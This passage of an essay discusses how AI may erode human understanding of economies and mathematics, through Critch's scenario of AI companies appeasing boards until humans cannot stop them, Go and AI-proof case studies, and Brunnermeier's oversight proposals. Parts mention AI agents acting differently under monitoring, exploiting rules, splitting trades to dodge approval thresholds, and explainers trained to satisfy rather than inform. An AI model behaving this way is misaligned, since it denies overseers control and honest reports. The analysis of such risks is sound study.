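The companies sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. Nobody can make a legal case against them either, because monopoly law depends on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers have never had so much. The good results therefore protect the companies. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

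Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others have to follow. Every version ends the same way, because competition favours faster production no matter who automates first. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will keep going even if one member wanders off. His account of competition resembles the Hayekian one, in which failures disappear without anybody needing to know why, except that in his story people are among the slow and costly things that competition removes.

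Christiano objected in the comments that this shouldn't happen if each company is loyal to its shareholders. A loyal company would automate and invest as fast as any other, and spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. If oxygen were running out, the company would work hard to secure it for its owners. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't simply explain to the board what was going wrong.

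Critch replied that the board would already have told the chief executive to stop consulting it, because meetings slowed the company down. Every board would wish that all companies could go back to consulting their boards, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. The company would become a little less loyal at each step, with its board's permission. Critch warns against treating nearly perfect loyalty as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies only if small lapses compound, and they might not, since a mostly loyal agent could also correct earlier mistakes.

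They also failed to agree on how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought it cost so little that companies that didn't do it would gain on the others very slowly. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that her share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to reinvestment, her wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so her share falls by only about a third.) Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny, but thought that small advantages could still decide who got ahead early on, when each was too slight to alarm a regulator.

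Another commenter pointed out that an agent told to serve shareholders by maximising the share price could harm them while following its instructions. A company can raise its share price while poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a rival whose shares she also owns. She would need an agent that was loyal to all her interests.

Christiano is more convincing about agents that really are loyal in this wider sense. An owner who can ask her agent what is happening and rely on an honest answer needs to understand much less herself. An economy that no human understood could then serve its owners well, which is a substantial point in favour of the Hayekian reply. It might not serve people who owned nothing and had no agent, so the rival view's concern about income would remain.

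The owners would also have to know that their agents were loyal. The board members in Critch's story can't tell from results, because a company that serves people and one that merely appeases them deliver the same cheap goods for years. They would learn more from someone who could read the company's plans for the local water supply.

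## Ways to keep or rebuild human understanding

People can learn from AI systems that outperform them, so AI could add to human understanding as well as remove it. Professional Go players are a well-measured example. In 2026, mathematicians began to face the task of learning from such systems on a much larger scale.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Commentators eventually worked out why AlphaGo's move 37 was good, but one move is little evidence that players learned to judge positions differently. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for a broader change in 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, simulate 10,000 ways the game could develop. They gave a move a higher score the closer the player's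 chance of winning after it was to her chance after the program's best move.

The scores hardly rose for 66 years. They rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017.

Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. The table gives the average quality of these moves and of all others, in points on their index, compared with an ordinary move before superhuman AI.

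| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Trying something new used to cost a player 0.61 points on average, but afterwards it cost her only about 0.1.

Memorising the program's favourite moves can explain at most part of the players' improvement. Move quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. It rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21.

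This looks like understanding by Brunnermeier's first definition, because the players could find good moves in positions that no machine had shown them. Like the coffee roaster, some may be unable to explain their skill, but they can practise together and correct each other.

The data end in 2021, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted. Go is also an unusually good setting for learning from a machine. Its rules stay the same, and a player can ask a program about any position. She has a strong reason to learn because she must choose her own moves in a tournament. After his defeat, Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." A clerk whose agent books every ship lacks that reason to learn, because she never has to book one herself.

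### Proofs that nobody had understood yet

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those known methods give. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so mathematicians could rely on the result before reading the argument.

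The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the paper claimed about one component of the proof, the model had to combine statements from all over the text. She thought parts of the construction were "alien craziness", but also that people could learn a lot from it.

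A month earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. It used to be a good proxy because someone who solved a famous problem had usually found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI can now produce a solution without anyone discussing, simplifying or writing up the ideas behind it.

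*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the work of proving a mathematical result into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and fitting it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so proofs pile up before the later ones, a condition Tao calls "proof indigestion". When he wrote the essay, a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert had volunteered to vouch for many of them, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves. Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a computer-verified proof incomplete if nobody could explain it.

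Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave a reply much like the Hayekian one. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he points out that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages, was already more than any one mathematician could fully absorb.

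Nguyen is right that mathematicians had no central understanding of that proof. But each part had a human author who could answer questions about it. When OpenAI released its results, many of the proofs had no such person. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. If they succeed, mathematicians will have rebuilt their distributed understanding after the AI produced the proof, with someone who understands each part.

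Several papers from November 2026 describe small groups simplifying work that AI produced. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solves a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to link every point in a network, such as joining a group of towns with the least cable. The best earlier methods either used random choices or took very slightly longer than linear time, which is time proportional to the size of the network. In a passage that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Khanna, Putterman and Song say that AI generated all the main ideas. They then verified the argument carefully, simplified it and clarified it. The AI disclosure in *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with an initial algorithm, which the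 human authors simplified by changing how it breaks up the network and replacing one of its subroutines.

*Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) describes in more detail what such work can achieve. ChatGPT 6 Astra disproved a conjecture by constructing an elaborate function and proving that it had the right properties, but no general method was visible in the argument. The human authors simplified it many times, mostly by discussing it among themselves, until they had a general framework and a short proof that they wrote from scratch. They then gave the framework to Astra, which used it to find a stronger result. Human understanding was therefore useful for making further progress, as well as satisfying to the people who had it.

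These authors chose which results to work on, and they were specialists in the right fields. Working through every result would take far more people. If each of OpenAI's 372 results needed three experts for a month, the full set would take 93 person-years, and AI companies have published more results since.

### Without a proof checker

A mathematician risks little by waiting to understand a verified proof, because the theorem will still be true in ten years, but an exporter has less time to understand her AI agent's decisions. Suppose the agent stops using a port in March. No program can certify that the decision was right, because that depends on the weather, labour disputes and what other exporters' agents do. If her staff learn the reason in September, the labour dispute behind it may be over, and the agent's supplier may have replaced the model.

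A proof also contains its own justification, so a patient reader can follow even a badly written one step by step and see why the theorem is true. But the record of a booking might contain only the ship, the port and the price, and her staff wouldn't necessarily learn anything more from a full log of the agent's computations.

A program can check parts of some business decisions, such as whether a schedule assigns two containers to the same space or whether a set of accounts adds up. But Brunnermeier expects a problem much like the indigestion Tao describes. Checking a single financial product or piece of advice may still be easier than creating it, but AI makes them so cheap to create that the total amount of checking becomes the bottleneck. The institutions that review prospectuses and rate securities are sized for the rate at which humans design products.

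The way Go players learn applies better to the economy. A shipping clerk could choose a port before looking at the agent's choice, then ask the agent what it would do if that port closed or fuel became more expensive. After a few hundred bookings, she might learn to predict its choices, even if she never saw its reasons. She would have to keep practising because conditions at ports change, unlike the rules of Go.

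If she practises for one hour in an eight-hour day, the firm pays an eighth of her wages for knowledge it may not need for years, and a rival that skips the training will have lower costs. Firms could also adopt a version of Tao's rule and use an agent only if an employee could give an expert talk on how it makes decisions. Mathematicians might accept such a rule because many of them want understanding from their work, but most firms would adopt it only if a law or an insurer required them to.

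### Brunnermeier's proposals and what they cost

Brunnermeier suggests several ways for financial regulators to prepare for markets that people can't understand. One is to divide a market into two venues, with slow and simple orders in one and fast AI trading in the other. If the AI venue malfunctions, people can still trade in the slow one. He compares this separation to the watertight compartments of a ship. The slow venue also keeps human traders in practice, so that it remains a usable fallback.

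Splitting trade between an AI venue and a human venue leaves each with fewer buyers and sellers than a single market would have. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100 tonnes of tin and could sell all of it on the AI venue at $25,000 a tonne. On the human venue, it finds buyers for only 60 tonnes at that price and has to sell the other 40 at $24,500, so it receives $20,000 less. Fund managers have a duty to get good prices for their clients, so many would leave for the AI venue unless the law prevented them.

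Keeping the venues apart would also be hard. If arbitrageurs can trade in both, they will carry any sudden price movement from the AI venue to the human one, just as they kept tin prices in Rotterdam and Penang close together. If the regulator bans arbitrage, tin may have two different prices, and the users of tin won't know which one to act on. Traders on the human venue could type in whatever an AI system recommended. Brunnermeier calls traders who are half human and half machine "AI-centaurs", and someone would have to decide which venue they belong in. He leaves open how to keep a human venue running without giving up too much in normal times.

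His second proposal is to replace finely tuned rules with simple, strict ones. Many bank regulations set different requirements for different kinds of loan, and each distinction gives an AI agent something to exploit. A simple rule might instead require a bank to fund at least 10% of its assets with its owners' money. The bank could then survive any fall of up to 10% in the value of its assets, whichever loans its agent had chosen. The regulator could know this without understanding the agent, provided that somebody had valued the assets honestly.

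Brunnermeier cites a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that shows why simple arrangements can work when one side doesn't know what the other might do. Suppose an investor pays a trading firm 30% of whatever it earns for her. She knows of one strategy the firm could use, which would earn $1 million on average and cost the firm $100,000 to carry out, leaving it with $200,000 ($300,000 − $100,000). The firm may have other strategies she doesn't know about, but it will choose one only if it makes at least $200,000 from it. For a 30% share to be that large, the strategy must earn at least about $667,000 on average, so the investor keeps at least about $467,000 even if she knows nothing about the strategy. Under Carroll's assumptions, no other kind of contract guarantees her more than the best fixed-percentage contract. But she has to know what the firm really earned, so the guarantee fails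 if the firm can falsify its results.

Brunnermeier admits that blunt rules "tax good and bad risk alike" and calls them a retreat. Under the 10% rule, a bank that makes very safe loans needs as much of its owners' money as one that makes risky loans. Both may then choose riskier loans, since safer ones no longer reduce the amount they need. Letting officials make exceptions would soften the rule, but he expects AI agents to discover any pattern in the exceptions unless officials make them at random.

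His third proposal is to require a person's approval for actions above some threshold, so that somebody is liable for them. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 trades a day and a supervisor needs ten minutes to examine one properly, so she can examine 48 in an eight-hour day. If 400 trades exceed the threshold, she will have little more than a minute for each and will probably start approving them without looking. If only the five largest exceed it, the agent can do a lot of damage with trades below it, and it might learn to split a large trade into several small ones.

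Even a perfect threshold wouldn't solve what Brunnermeier considers the deeper problem, which is that authorisation presupposes understanding. A supervisor who can't understand a trade approves it blindly, and making her liable doesn't give her control. Liability could still help indirectly, because a supervisor who might lose her job over a bad trade has a reason to refuse trades she can't explain. The firm would then have a reason to buy an agent whose trades she could explain, though it could also look for a less demanding supervisor.

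### When nobody can afford to use the off switch

If rules and supervisors fail, a regulator could stop the machines from trading. A five-second pause helped end the flash crash of 6 May 2010, and Brunnermeier agrees that such automatic halts have been useful. But strategic AI traders could learn to exploit them, for example by triggering a halt to shut out rivals or by placing orders to profit when trading resumes. Halts can also cause the fall they are meant to stop, because traders who see one coming rush to sell before it starts.

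A switch that turned off AI trading altogether would be more dangerous. Suppose a bank has bought $100 million of shares, and its agent is halfway through selling contracts that would protect the bank if the shares fell. If the regulator turns off the agent, the bank is left with $50 million of unprotected shares. Other firms are in the same position, and the programs that used to buy from them have also stopped. Their lenders may demand cash immediately, which forces them to sell when there are hardly any buyers. Brunnermeier therefore calls the switch partly an illusion. Once society depends on AI trading, turning it off may do more harm than the fault the regulator wanted to stop.

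The separate human venue would make the switch more usable, because the regulator could let essential trades move there. But the venue would have to be large enough. If it normally handles 5% of all trading, it would need to handle 20 times its usual volume to take over the rest. Even if only a quarter of trades were essential, it would face five times the volume its traders were used to.

Brunnermeier also wants firms to be able to switch to rival AI models or to earlier versions of the same model. An earlier version can keep a market running at machine speed, and people have had longer to study it. But switching back doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault as the current one.

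### AI systems as explainers

People who can't understand an AI agent could ask another AI system to explain it. Brunnermeier proposes giving regulators a permanent advantage by forbidding companies to release a model publicly unless regulators already have a more capable one. Regulators would presumably have to get that model from the companies that build the best ones, so they would depend on the firms they oversee. They would also have to find out whether the model's explanations were true.

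Members of the public could hire explainers too. Suppose a cooperative of coffee farmers wants to know why an exporter's agent pays some members 20% less than others. Brunnermeier regards an agent's account of itself as cheap talk and recommends testing it by varying the inputs, observing behaviour or examining the model's internal workings. The cooperative could hire an independent AI system to vary the inputs and observe how the agent responds, even if the exporter refused access to the agent's internal workings.

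Suppose that, according to the explainer, the agent cuts the price whenever beans contain more than 12% moisture and ignores everything else about them. The cooperative can test this by offering the exporter ten pairs of lots that differ only in moisture, one at 11% and the other at 13%, and ten pairs that differ only in which side of the river they come from. If the wetter lot gets a lower price in all of the first ten pairs, and both lots get the same price in each of the second ten, the farmers have good evidence for the explanation, even if they don't trust the explainer, and a reason to dry their beans a little longer.

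The tests cover only the differences somebody thought to try. The exporter may also replace its agent the following week. A strategic agent might also behave differently during a test. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which AI models changed their behaviour when they detected signs of monitoring, though the researchers designed the experiments to elicit this.

Moshkovitz was in a stronger position than the farmers when she asked Astra about the Unique Games proof, because she had spent years on the subject and could judge whether an answer made sense. She could also look up each claim in the paper. Someone with her knowledge can learn from an unreliable explainer because she can catch its mistakes. A farmer who knows nothing about statistics or pricing has to trust the explanation or find an expert who can check it. Like the chains of trust Hardwig described, this one has to end with someone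 who has the evidence.

Fluent explanations can make the problem worse. Tao thinks AI can write up a proof so smoothly that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and these show readers where to slow down. As a student, Tao struggled through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought. A farmer who reads a clear page about moisture may feel that she understands the agent, but she can find out only by trying to predict its next price.

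How people choose and reward explainers also matters. If the exporter pays for an explainer, it has an interest in choosing one that makes low prices sound fair. If farmers rate explainers by how satisfying their answers are, developers will train them to give satisfying answers, much as the AI systems in Christiano's story learned to produce good reports. The cooperative could instead pay an explainer based on how well its explanations predict prices the agent hasn't set yet.

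The farmers could also consult several explainers. If three explainers are each wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot, like the tin buyers' agents that all ran the same model, they could all make the same mistake, and the farmers would see no disagreement that could reveal it.
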